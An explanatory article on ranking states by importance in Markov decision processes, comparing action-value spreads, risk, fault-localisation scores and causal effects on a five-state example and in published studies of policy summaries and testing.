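# Ranking states by importance in Markov decision processes, and the transition risk such rankings miss

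## Policies, safety properties and a five-state example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps and whose actions have random outcomes. Economists, ecologists and telecommunications engineers use MDPs, which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. They are also the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions and, for each action available in each state, the probability of every possible next state.

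*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square the robot can try to move east or southeast. If it tries east, it moves there with probability 0.6 and stays where it was with probability 0.4. The robot chooses the action but not the result. Each of the two results is a transition, which is a triple of state, action and next state. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and for any given s and a these probabilities add up to 1.

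The Markov assumption is that transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so knowing how the agent got there would not improve a forecast of where it goes next. This strong assumption makes it possible to assign a single number to a state without considering its past.

A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Some policies randomise or depend on the history of the run, but the simplest kind assigns one fixed action to each state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that this kind is enough to reach a target with the highest possible probability. Once a policy has fixed the action in every state, only chance determines what happens next. The result is the induced Markov chain, which moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, π(s), s′), where π(s) is the action that the policy picks in s. A run is one passage through this chain.

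### The example

The example has five states: a start A, a junction J, a slippery passage C, a goal G and a failure state F. A run ends when it reaches G or F.

| State | Action | Next state, with probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | the only one | J 0.5, C 0.5 |
| J | left | G 1 |
| J | right | F 1 |
| C | slow | G 0.9, F 0.1 |
| C | fast | G 0.9, F 0.1 |

The policy picks left at J and slow at C, so three runs are possible. The agent goes from A through J to G with probability 0.5, from A through C to G with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and from A through C to F with probability 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

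### Safety probabilities and action values

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, here that the agent never reaches F. The safety probability of a state is the probability that a run from that state satisfies the property. Failure is permanent. *EigenSafe* (2025), a paper on robot safety, also counts a robot as having failed once it leaves the set of allowed states, whatever it does afterwards.

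*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes classical safety, which requires a safety probability of 1, from probabilistic safety, which tolerates the bad event up to some acceptable probability. It notes that classical safety is unattainable in many settings. It is unattainable from A because no policy can keep the agent out of C, where every action has at least a 0.1 chance of failure. People therefore set a threshold instead. For example, *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) required the policies of a simulated drone to avoid buildings, and to stay within bounds, with probability at least 0.95.

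Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, give the example of a chemical plant that can explode, where the reward is the plant's yield. If a large penalty for explosions is added to this reward, a good policy will tend to avoid them, but the penalty does not show how probable an explosion still is. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore compute that probability separately. They call it the risk of a state, and it equals 1 minus the safety probability.

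The calculation runs backwards from the end states. Write V(s) for the safety probability of s under the policy. A run that has arrived at G is safe for good, so V(G) = 1, and V(F) = 0. Every other state takes the average of its successors, weighted by the transition probabilities:

V(s) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, π(s), s′) × V(s′)

V(J) = 1 × 1 = 1

V(C) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

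V(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95

The last figure agrees with the list of runs, since 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, the policy is just safe enough from A but not from C.

Listing every run is impractical in a larger model because the number of runs grows too quickly, whereas the backward calculation needs only one equation per state. If the model has loops, a single backward pass is not enough, and the equations are usually solved by value iteration. This method starts with 1 at the target states and 0 elsewhere, then applies the averaging rule to all states repeatedly until the values settle. In a model with loops, an agent may also wander forever, never failing but never reaching the goal. The probability of avoiding failure is therefore computed as 1 minus the probability of reaching F, rather than as the probability of reaching G. The two are equal in the five-state example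 because every run ends in G or F.

Probabilistic model checking computes from a model the probability that a property holds, either exactly or to a chosen numerical precision. It can be very fast. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) apply their program Storm to Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit from four trees before a raven arrives. The model has 22,469 states, and Storm took about 0.015 seconds of value iteration to find that the best policy wins with probability 0.631.

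An action value is the same sort of number for a state and an action together. It is the expected reward, or in this case the safety probability, after taking a given action in a given state:

Q(s, a) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s, a, s′) × V(s′)

At J, left has value 1 and right has value 0. At C, slow and fast both have value 0.9. The single action at A has value 0.95. Geibel and Wysotzki assume that after the first action the agent returns to its policy, while Pranger and colleagues assume that it continues as safely as possible. Both conventions give the same values in the five-state example because following the policy is already the safest option in every state, but the values can differ widely for a bad policy.

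In practice, action values seldom differ as much as 1 and 0. Volk and colleagues look at a throw of the die in a reduced, two-tree version of Orchard that lets the player take either kind of fruit. One choice gives a winning probability of 19/24 (about 0.79), and the other gives 20/27 (about 0.74).

### Why anyone ranks states

The example's policy can be stated in half a sentence, but the policy for the full Orchard game is a list with an entry for every state. When Volk and colleagues compressed that list into a decision tree with default settings, the tree had 15 layers. With some hand-made predicates and a more computationally intensive search, they found a small decision tree that amounts to picking from whichever fruit tree has the most fruit left. Orchard is a small model. Pranger and colleagues tested policies on a grid with 196 states, a drone problem with 25,517 and an Atari skiing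 game with about 2.2 million. A person can't realistically read 2.2 million decisions, and Pranger and colleagues say that testing all of them one by one is infeasible.

Many of the decisions make no difference, in some states because only one action is available. Orchard has 22,469 states and 29,354 pairs of a state and an available action, so at most 6,885 states offer the player more than one action. Even where there is a choice, it may not matter. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) conjectured in *Ranking Policy Decisions* that only a small share of a trained policy's decisions improves on a default action, a simple substitute such as "repeat the previous action". They applied this idea to grid mazes, balancing a pole on a cart, and Atari games. Policies that took the default action in most states, often in 90% of them, performed about as well as the originals or slightly worse.

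More recently, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, had a language-model agent answer 70 questions by searching the web, which gave them 294 states. At each state they sampled the next action several times, let the agent finish deterministically each time, and measured how much the final reward varied. It hardly varied in more than half of the states, but its standard deviation was above 0.4 in about 10%. This is the pattern Pouget and colleagues expected, though 70 questions and one type of agent are not much to generalise from.

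The few important states are not always easy to spot by eye. When a robot stacks cubes, the moment when the gripper lines up with the cube looks uneventful, but Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Small Mistakes Matter* that a small error there can ruin the grasp, while an error of the same size earlier, as the arm reaches out, is usually recoverable. Counting visits does not help either. In the pole-balancing task, the pole spends most of its time near upright, but the important decisions are made when it is about to fall.

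This is why researchers are interested in state importance, which means any score of how much a state, or the decision made in it, matters to a stated outcome. One can sort the states by this score and start with the most important. Pranger and colleagues use the order to decide where to test a policy. Ciftci and colleagues use it to decide which demonstrations a robot should imitate most closely. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists a policy's critical states among the ways to summarise it for people.

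### Which state is the important one?

In the five-state example, every failure occurs at C, the slippery passage, and about 50 of 1,000 runs from A end in F. The choice of action at C makes no difference, since slow and fast carry the same 0.1 chance of failure. The choice matters greatly at J, although nothing ever goes wrong there under this policy. Which state counts as more important therefore depends on whether importance measures the effect of the choice or the risk of failure.

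C is an extreme case, but the Orchard game shows a similar effect. Volk and colleagues also let the probability of each face of the die vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. With optimal play, the chance of winning then ranged from 0.43 to 0.80, and they remark that this small change to the die matters much more than the player's strategy.

The trouble lies in the word "important", which can stand for at least three different questions.

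States can be ranked by how much the decision made there changes the outcome. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) gives the classic version, in which a state is important if its best action is worth much more than its worst. In the example, J is the important state by this measure. C and A both score zero, A because it has only one action. Ciftci and colleagues use a related idea to divide states into critical and forgiving ones, but they consider only small deviations from the intended action.

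States can also be ranked by their role in failures. *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) aims to help debug systems such as communication protocols, so the target in its models is the error. It scores a state by how likely a run is to visit it on the way to that target, and a state that no such run visits gets zero. By this measure, J scores zero, while C and A score highest. A's high score doesn't help explain what goes wrong, though, because every run starts there.

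The remaining question is where the danger is greatest, and the natural score for this is Geibel and Wysotzki's risk. Leaving out F itself, C has a risk of 0.1, A has 0.05 and J has none, so C ranks first again, this time alone. But the riskiest state isn't always the one that most failures pass through. For example, we could add a sixth state that the agent enters from A once in a thousand runs (at the expense of J) and from which it always fails. That state would have a risk of 1, ten times that of C, but only about one failure in fifty would pass through it.

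The question about decisions also depends less on the policy than the other two do, because it is mostly about what a policy could do in a state rather than what this particular policy does. Suppose that the policy picked right at J instead of left. The safety probability from A would fall to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, the risk at J would rise from 0 to 1, and ten out of every eleven failures would happen there. J would move from the bottom of the list to well above C, both for danger and for the path of failures. J's answer to the question about decisions would stay the same, since left would still be worth 1 and right 0.

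## Ranking states by how much their action values differ

Ranking states by the effect of the decision takes little work. One first needs an action value for every action in every state. A model can supply these, but people usually take them from the agent itself, because many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate action values anyway. One then reduces the values in each state to a single score and sorts the states by it. The usual score is the action-value spread:

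I(s) = the largest Q(s, a) − the smallest Q(s, a), over all actions a available in s

In the five-state example, J scores 1 − 0 = 1, while A and C score 0.

### Origins in teaching

This score was used to time advice to learning agents before it was used to explain policies. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained agent watch another agent learn the same task and suggest actions, but only a fixed number of times. They proposed that the teacher save its advice for states where the spread reached some threshold, rather than follow the simplest plan of using it all at the start, reasoning that games have calm moments, when any move will do, and tense ones. When they plotted the spread over a typical game of Pac-Man, it peaked periodically.

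Torrey and Taylor credit the formula to Clouse, who had used it to approximate how confident a learner was in a state. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) cites Clouse's 1996 work as the case in which the student asks for advice, and Torrey and Taylor's as the case in which the teacher offers it. The meaning of the spread therefore depends on whose values are used. If they come from a half-trained learner, a large spread shows only that the learner has formed a strong preference. Showing that the choice matters requires accurate values, which is why Torrey and Taylor used the teacher's values rather than the student's.

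They also noticed that a teacher who uses the spread to decide when to advise will waste some advice on states where the student would have acted correctly anyway. They therefore tested a version in which the student announces its action and the teacher steps in only if that action is wrong. Anyone who uses the spread to judge a policy must similarly check which action the policy takes. For example, J's score of 1 is a reason to look at J, but one still has to check whether the policy goes left there.

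### Four formulas

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, brought the spread into the explanation of policies, and others have since varied the formula.

Huber and colleagues scored a state by subtracting its second-best action value, rather than its worst, from its best. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, used this version of HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline.

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average one. They call a state critical if

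the largest Q(s, a) − the average Q(s, a) > t

for some threshold t. The left-hand side is what an agent would lose, on average, by picking its action at random. They also give a version that needs no action values and instead counts a state as critical if the policy's choice there is close to deterministic. This only works for policies that act randomly when the choice doesn't matter, so Huang and colleagues trained theirs with a bonus for randomness. Even then, they found the action values more reliable.

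Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, used the variance of the action values, with every action weighted equally. They derived it by asking how much the choice of action reduces uncertainty about the final reward. This reduction is the variance of the reward when the agent acts at random in s, minus the average variance that remains once the action is known, and it equals the variance of Q(s, a) across the actions. At J, a random choice gives 1 or 0 with equal probability, which is a variance of 0.25. No uncertainty remains after the choice, so J scores 0.25. At C, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but all of it remains after the choice, so C scores 0. The derivation makes explicit that a hazard common to every action adds nothing to the score, which is true of all four formulas.

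With two actions per state, the four formulas always give the same order. They come apart when there are more. Suppose that J had four exits, each of which led with certainty to either G or F:

| Action values at J | Largest − smallest | Best − second best | Best − average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 |

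The spread is the same whether one exit is fatal or three are. The gap to the second-best action is zero whenever at least two exits are safe. Variance is highest when half of the exits are fatal, and it is the same for one fatal exit as for one safe exit. Only the comparison with the average rises steadily with the number of fatal exits, which makes it the natural choice if the worry is that the agent might act at random. The spread is better suited to finding every state where a disastrous action exists.

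Karino and colleagues checked their score on a 121-cell maze where the most important state is obvious. A column of cliffs with a single gap in the middle divides the maze, and the score was highest at the gap. In the Atari game Breakout, the score picked out frames in which the agent had to move the paddle to save the ball, but not a frame in which the paddle was already certain to hit it. Karino and colleagues also used the score to speed up learning. Their agent mostly took the action it currently rated best in the 10% of states with the highest scores, and explored elsewhere. This cut the median number of steps needed to learn the shortest path through the maze from 22,815 to 6,450. These results are decent evidence that the score finds states where the choice of action matters, at least in small problems that the agent can explore thoroughly.

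### Do the top states help people judge a policy?

Amir and Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm shows people clips of an agent's play instead of a sorted list of states. It runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five moments with the largest spread in action values, replacing the lowest-scoring one whenever it finds a higher-scoring one. Each clip shows 40 consecutive states, because a single frame means little without context.

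They tested these clips on three agents that had trained on Ms. Pac-Man for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf, with a 10-cent bonus for picking the better agent. Each person did this with HIGHLIGHTS clips, with clips from random moments, and with clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with the opening clips, which misled people about one pair, possibly because the best agent took more risks early on. The odds were only 2.4 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, and that difference was significant only when people compared the 400-game agent with the 2,000-game one.

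The most important moments in a game can all look alike, so Amir and Amir also built a variant that compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary. In a second experiment with 48 people, the original HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs of agents, with an odds ratio of 3.1. The variant's more diverse clips beat the original on the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, with an odds ratio of 4.2.

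So the spread is a good way to choose what to show people, at least in Pac-Man. But the participants only had to say which agent was better overall, not predict where an agent would fail. Their confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy, and Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary don't realise how much it leaves out.

Later studies have mostly used HIGHLIGHTS as a baseline to improve on. Amitai and Amir suspected that it would be less useful for comparing two competent agents, since both would tend to rate the same states as important and act correctly in them. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog must cross a road and a river, to average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Of 74 participants, some saw HIGHLIGHTS clips of each agent separately, and the others saw moments at which two agents disagreed about what to do. The second group was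 significantly better at identifying the stronger agent in all three pairings. People in the HIGHLIGHTS group found the best agent indecisive, apparently because one of its five clips showed the frog hopping back and forth between logs. With so few clips, a single unusual one can heavily influence how people judge an agent. HIGHLIGHTS helped people compare agents when they differed a lot in skill.

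*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) kept the clips but added a breakdown of each action value by type of reward. People did better with the breakdown than with the clips alone, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023).

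The most recent comparison, *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), tested written summaries against video. A language model summarised each agent's behaviour from written logs of 50 episodes. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door in a small grid world. Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summary to the video that the more varied version of HIGHLIGHTS produced. But when participants had to match a summary to a video of the right agent, the two formats did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. People seem to prefer being told what a policy does to working it out themselves, but the study gives little reason to think that they understand the policy better as a result. It also changed both the format and the selection of material, so it can't show whether the spread picks the right moments.

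Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, used several criteria to choose clips for video summaries of an agent. They found that people who saw only the agent's good moments or only its bad ones formed false expectations. Clips of frequently and infrequently visited states gave a more accurate impression of its general ability. A ranking by spread doesn't measure how often a state comes up, so a person who watches only the top-ranked states may badly misjudge how the agent usually behaves.

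### Adding closeness to the goal

In December 2025, *Know your Trajectory* proposed multiplying the spread by a second factor:

I(s, a) = spread of s × R(s, a)

The argument for R is that the score should also reflect how committed the agent is to its choice, since a large spread matters less if several actions are nearly as good as the best. The paper tries several versions of R, including one based on how random the policy is. The version that worked best is |V(s) / V(goal)|, the value of the current state relative to the value of the goal. The paper uses it as a measure of closeness to the goal, and it doesn't measure commitment. Averaging I(s, a) over a run gives a score for the whole run.

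The experiments used runs from all stages of training, good and bad, and compared the five that each score ranked highest. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, the top five by plain spread averaged 117 points and lasted until the time limit of 1,000 steps. With the goal term, the top five were successful landings that averaged 207 points and 319 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent is rewarded for swinging up a jointed pendulum quickly, the top runs barely differed in length (68.8 steps against 70.0). A further test started from the best run that each score had found and forced the agent to deviate from it, one state at a time. Deviating from the runs chosen with the goal term worsened the results, whereas some deviations from the runs chosen by spread improved them.

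These results show that the new score is better at finding good runs, which is different from finding important decisions. Multiplying by the state's value ranks states higher when things are already going well, which is the opposite of what someone looking for danger needs. If the policy in the five-state example made its most serious possible mistake, choosing "right" at J, then V(J) would be 0 and J's score would fall from 1 to 1 × 0 = 0, removing J from the top of the list.

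The ratio is also awkward when values are negative. In Acrobot every step subtracts a point, so the ratio, taken literally, grows as the agent gets further from the goal. The paper also notes that ranking a fully trained agent's runs explains little because they are nearly equal in quality.

### Where the ranking misleads

Every formula so far depends on correct action values. An agent learns the value of an action by taking it, and a trained agent seldom takes actions it considers bad. Its estimates for those actions may come from a few trials early in training, when it was still playing poorly. The smallest value in the spread usually belongs to such an action. Suppose an agent starts with all its estimates at 0, settles on slow at C and never tries fast. Its estimates will end up at 0.9 for slow and 0 for fast, so C will score 0.9, almost as high as J, even though its true score is 0.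 Amir and Amir suggest poor estimates as one possible reason why their participants clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS clips only for the best-trained agent. Computing the values from a model, if one is available, avoids the problem.

A ranking based on the agent's own values can also miss states whose importance the agent hasn't learned. A self-driving car that hasn't learned to stop at red lights may give them a low score. Huang and colleagues hoped that people who saw which states a policy treats as critical could notice that red lights were missing and refuse to use the car. In their first study, 72 people judged policies for the game Pong. Some of them saw a handmade set of critical states that contained at most one error. People trusted the policy significantly less when it took a wrong action in one of these states. Their trust did not fall significantly when a critical state was missing,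 although they tended to take over from the policy somewhat more often. Pong is simple and the groups were small, but it makes sense that people find it harder to notice a missing state than a wrong action. Readers should therefore list the states that ought to be near the top before they look at such a ranking.

A state can also have a large spread even though a wrong move there is easy to undo. Amitai and colleagues wanted to show people what would have happened if a simulated car on a highway had taken its second-best action. They first chose states by the difference in action values, but the car would deviate for one step and then return to its original path, so the two videos looked almost identical. They instead let both versions run for seven steps and scored the state by the difference in value between the two places where the car ended up. They note that the problem depends on the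 domain, since some mistakes can't be undone.

An accurate action value already accounts for recovery, because it assumes that the agent returns to its policy after the deviation. A large spread therefore means that the wrong move loses reward, but the loss may be brief. A car that earns reward for staying in the right-hand lane might lose some by leaving it briefly, with no lasting effect. This is less of a concern when the values are safety probabilities. If the agent can reliably undo a move before anything bad happens, the move hardly changes the safety probability, and the spread stays small.

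The spread also depends on how bad the worst action is, even if no sensible agent would take it. Amir and Amir raise this as a limitation in domains with many actions. Suppose we give the agent at C a third action, "jump off the edge", which always leads to F. The policy still picks slow, and every run goes as before, but C's score rises from 0 to 0.9. If we added the same action everywhere, each state's score would equal its best action value, and the ranking would list the safest states first. The gap between the best and second-best actions avoids this, since it stays at 0 for C, but it misses states with two good actions and many terrible ones. It seems best to restrict the spread to actions the agent might plausibly take, though someone has to decide which actions count as plausible.

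Even with accurate values and a sensible set of actions, the top states may not be useful as guidance. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, computed the spread for two policies in a small version of Pac-Man, one trained to eat all the food and the other to hunt the ghost. For the first policy, Pac-Man was right next to food in the highest-scoring states, where eating it or moving away makes a large difference. For the second, Pac-Man was close to the ghost, where one wrong move could get Pac-Man eaten. Luss and colleagues point out that one would not tell a player to aim for these positions. They prefer to explain a policy through intermediate goals, such as the doorway to the next room. They show only a few examples and did not include the spread in their user study, but the point needs little evidence because the formula doesn't measure whether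 a state is a good place to be. This is hardly a drawback for a tester, since a position next to the ghost is a sensible place to check what the policy does.

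## Ranking states by replacing decisions and observing the outcome

To rank states without relying on the agent's own action values, one can replace the policy's decision in a state with another action and observe how the run ends. This requires no access to the policy's internals, but it does require a simulator or another setting where failures do no harm. If an accurate model exists and is small enough, model checking can compute the effect of a replacement exactly, as importance-driven testing does.

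### A method from software testing

Pouget and colleagues adapted fault localisation, a technique that programmers use to find bugs. The programmer runs a program on many test inputs and records which lines each test executed and whether it passed. A line that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is a likely culprit. Sun, Chockler and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization*, had already replaced lines of code with the pixels of an image, to find out which pixels made a neural network give the image its label. Pouget and colleagues replaced them with the states of a decision process. The method has seven steps:

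1. Choose a pass condition that divides runs into successes and failures, such as "the pole never fell".
2. Choose a default action.
3. Choose a mutation rate, the probability of replacing the policy's decision in a state with the default action.
4. Choose a state abstraction, a rule that treats similar states as one. Without it, an agent that sees the world through a camera might never visit the same state twice.
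5. Run the agent many times. When a run first reaches a state, decide at random whether to replace the decision there, and stick to that for the rest of the run.
6. For each state, take the runs that visited it and count four things: passes with the decision kept (KP), failures with it kept (KF), passes with it replaced (RP) and failures with it replaced (RF).
7. Turn the four counts into a score and sort the states by it.

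Any state that no run visits gets the lowest possible score. Pouget and colleagues used 5,000 runs for CartPole, a pole-balancing task, and computing the ranking took about ten minutes. For most Atari games, it took about half an hour.

Programmers have invented many scores for the last step, and none is best for every program. Pouget and colleagues used four:

Ochiai = KP / √((KP + RP) × (KP + KF))

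Tarantula = x / (x + y), where x = KP / (KP + RP) and y = KF / (KF + RF)

Zoltar = KP / (KP + RP + KF + 10,000 × RP × KF / KP)

Wong-II = KP − KF

In Tarantula, x is the share of passing runs that kept the decision, and y is the share of failing runs that kept it.

### The five-state example

Suppose we run the example's policy 1,000 times with a mutation rate of 0.5. A run passes if it never reaches F. The default action is "right" at J and "fast" at C, while A has only one action, so a replacement there changes nothing. If every frequency matches its probability, 500 runs go to J and 500 to C, and the counts are as follows:

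| State | Kept, passed | Kept, failed | Replaced, passed | Replaced, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 250 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| C | 225 | 25 | 225 | 25 |
| A | 350 | 150 | 350 | 150 |

They give these scores:

| State | Ochiai | Tarantula | Zoltar | Wong-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 250 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.0009 | 200 |
| A | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 200 |

All four measures rank J first, as the action-value spread does. Only Zoltar gives a score near zero to C, where the decision makes no difference. Tarantula gives any such decision 0.5. If a fraction p of the runs through a state pass whatever the agent does there, Ochiai gives the state √((1 − mutation rate) × p), so a decision that makes no difference scores higher in states where more runs pass.

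This can put states in the wrong order. For example, if 500 runs visit another state, where keeping the decision gives a 0.6 chance of passing and replacing it gives 0.4, its counts are 150, 100, 100 and 150. Its Ochiai score is 0.6, lower than C's 0.67, and Zoltar and Wong-II also put it below C. Only Tarantula ranks it correctly, giving it 0.6 and C 0.5. But Tarantula also gives a decision the full score of 1 if no run fails when it is kept, even if replacing it causes only one failure in a hundred runs.

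Real counts are also noisy. With 250 runs and a failure rate of 0.1, the number of failures typically varies by about five either way, so C could easily have 20 failures when the decision is kept and 30 when it is replaced. Its Tarantula score would then be 0.56. The scores are even noisier for states that few runs visit.

### Which outcome should count?

The standard formulas give high scores to elements that appear in failing tests, because programmers want to find the lines that cause failures. Pouget and colleagues print the formulas in that form. Taken literally, these give high scores to decisions that the agent kept in failed runs, so C would rank above J, with an Ochiai score of 0.22 against 0. Pouget and colleagues can't have intended this, because they call a decision less important if the default action would be a very good option. Sun and colleagues print the same formulas for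 pixels and remark that they are "slightly abusing the notions of passing and failing tests". The formulas given above swap passes and failures so that a high score means that success depends on the decision. Anyone who programs the method should first check the direction of the ranking on a small example.

The literal formulas are useful for finding decisions where the default would have done better, while counting kept-and-passed runs finds the decisions that make a policy succeed. Suppose the policy wrongly picks right at J, and the default is left. All 250 runs that keep the decision fail, and all 250 that replace it pass. J then scores 1 under the literal formulas and comes first. It scores 0 when kept-and-passed is the counted event, which puts the policy's worst mistake at the bottom of the list. A tester needs the literal ranking at least as much as the other, and both come from the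 same runs.

### Testing a ranking by pruning

Nobody has a list of the truly important states in an Atari game, so a ranking is hard to check directly. Pouget and colleagues instead pruned the policy. They kept its decisions in the top-ranked states and repeated the previous action everywhere else, then restored its decisions in more states until the pruned policy earned 90% of the original reward. They compared the results with those of a random ranking, and also measured how often each pruned policy still used the original policy's decisions.

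| Task | States restored, fault localisation | States restored, random | Steps using the original policy, fault localisation | Steps using the original policy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 65% | 22% | 69% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 99% | 76% | 98% |
| Breakout | 10% | 100% | 54% | 99% |
| Pong | 21% | 79% | 42% | 78% |
| Phoenix | 30% | 92% | 97% | 92% |
| Star Gunner | 40% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

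MiniGrid is a small maze in which the agent must find the gap in a wall. The other tasks are Atari games, except for CartPole.

The ranking is clearly informative. The fault localisation figures use whichever of the four formulas did best at each point, which gives fault localisation an advantage over a single random ranking, but this advantage is unlikely to explain gaps as wide as 31% against 65%.

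Counting restored states makes the pruned policies look simpler than they are. In Star Gunner, the default action replaced the policy's decision in 60% of the states, but the agent spent only 1% of its time in them. In six of the 23 Atari games, the pruned policy never regained 90% of the reward under either ranking. In 13 of the other 17, it still used the original decisions in at least 84% of its steps. Breakout is the only task where the pruned policy regained 90% of the reward with the default action in 90% of states, although the paper describes that share as common.

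Part of the problem is that the agent keeps reaching states that are not in the ranking. The pruned policies took the default action in these states, even after the experimenters had restored the original action in every ranked state. In Boxing, 75% of the states the agent visited were unranked, and it recovered only 30% of the original performance.

The experiment also tested a ranking by visit frequency. This ranking did well when measured by the number of states restored, because restoring a few common states restores most of what the agent does. It did much worse when Pouget and colleagues counted steps, because the pruned policy hardly ever used the default action. In the five-state example, visit frequency would rank A first, although the agent has no choice there.

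Pruning is a reasonable test for rankings meant to explain how a policy earns its reward, but a weaker one for rankings meant to identify decisions that matter for safety. A decision that prevents a disaster in one run out of a thousand hardly affects average reward, so a ranking can place it near the bottom and still do well on the pruning test.

Another experiment compared a good CartPole policy with one that earned less than half as much reward. The two policies agreed on about 64% of actions overall, but on 80% in the top-ranked tenth of states. Pouget and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaker policy had learned the most important decisions first. For a tester, it means a policy can do fairly well in the top-ranked states and still perform poorly overall.

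Pouget and colleagues did not test whether the ranking helps people understand a policy. They cite mixed research on programmers. One study found that programmers don't work through ranked lists in order, while a later, larger study found that the lists helped them considerably, even when the rankings were mediocre.

### What the choices do to the ranking

The ranking compares each decision with a default action, so it depends on which default is used. If the default at J were left, which is also the policy's choice, replacing the decision would change nothing. Pouget and colleagues coloured a MiniGrid path by importance and found that the places where the agent had to turn scored higher than the straight stretches. This is expected if the default is to repeat the previous action, because the default and the policy agree on a straight path.

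They also tried a random action as the default. In most games this changed the results by ten percentage points or less, and they conclude that the choice of default does not affect their findings. That is fair for the finding that fault localisation beats random ranking, but the results for some tasks changed a lot. To regain 90% of the reward, the CartPole agent had to use the original policy in 61% of steps, up from 22%, and the Pong agent in 96%, up from 42%. For Phoenix, the share fell from 97% to 71%. Three games that had reached 90% of the reward no longer did.

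The pass condition matters as much. Suppose a run passed only if the agent also reached G quickly, and going slowly through C took too long. The policy's decision at C would then cause every run through C to fail, although neither the policy nor its safety had changed. Fault localisation works best with roughly equal numbers of passes and failures, so Pouget and colleagues set the reward needed to pass with that balance in mind. This helps the statistics, but nobody may care about the resulting threshold. The threshold can also hide decisions that matter only after the agent has collected enough reward to pass.

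Pouget and colleagues suggest that someone testing a car might use "was there a crash?" as the condition and "continue driving forwards" as the default. Crashes are presumably rare with a decent policy. The tester can get more of them by raising the mutation rate, which is the share of decisions replaced by the default, but the runs then show less of how the policy normally drives. Pouget and colleagues chose their rates by hand, replacing 20% of decisions in MiniGrid and the Atari games and 40% in CartPole.

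An abstraction that is too coarse merges states that call for different decisions. If J and C looked alike, their combined counts would be 475, 25, 225 and 275, with an Ochiai score of 0.80, and a tester could no longer see that J accounts for the whole effect. If the abstraction is too fine, the agent keeps reaching unranked states, as in Boxing. The standard abstraction for the Atari games shrank each screen to 18 by 14 grey pixels. For Breakout, Pouget and colleagues also tried keeping only the rough positions of the ball and the paddle. With this abstraction, the pruned agent needed the original policy in 41% of steps rather than 54%, but had to restore 40% of the abstract states rather than 10%.

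### One decision at a time

The scores above mix the effect of one decision with the effects of the others replaced in the same run. In *Causal policy ranking*, McNamee and Chockler (2021) replace a single decision and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. Their score, which they call the causal effect of the decision, is the expected reward with the policy's action minus the expected reward with a randomly chosen action in its place.

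At J, the policy's action has value 1 and a random action has an average value of 0.5, so a random replacement has an effect of 0.5. McNamee and Chockler measure the effect from the start of the run, which halves it to 0.25 because only half of the runs reach J. Always replacing the action with "right" and measuring from J gives an effect of 1. At C, the effect is 0 in every version.

When measured from the state itself, this effect is almost the same as Huang and colleagues' comparison between the best action and the average one, except that it uses the action the policy actually takes instead of the best one. If the policy went right at J, the effect would be 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, and a negative effect means the decision does harm. The score is easier to interpret than Ochiai's because a decision that makes no difference always gets 0.

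McNamee and Chockler compared their causal ranking with one from fault localisation on 20 MiniGrid mazes in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into lava. Pruned policies recovered their reward about equally quickly with either ranking. The results are preliminary and cover only one kind of maze. The main argument for the causal score is that its meaning is clearer.

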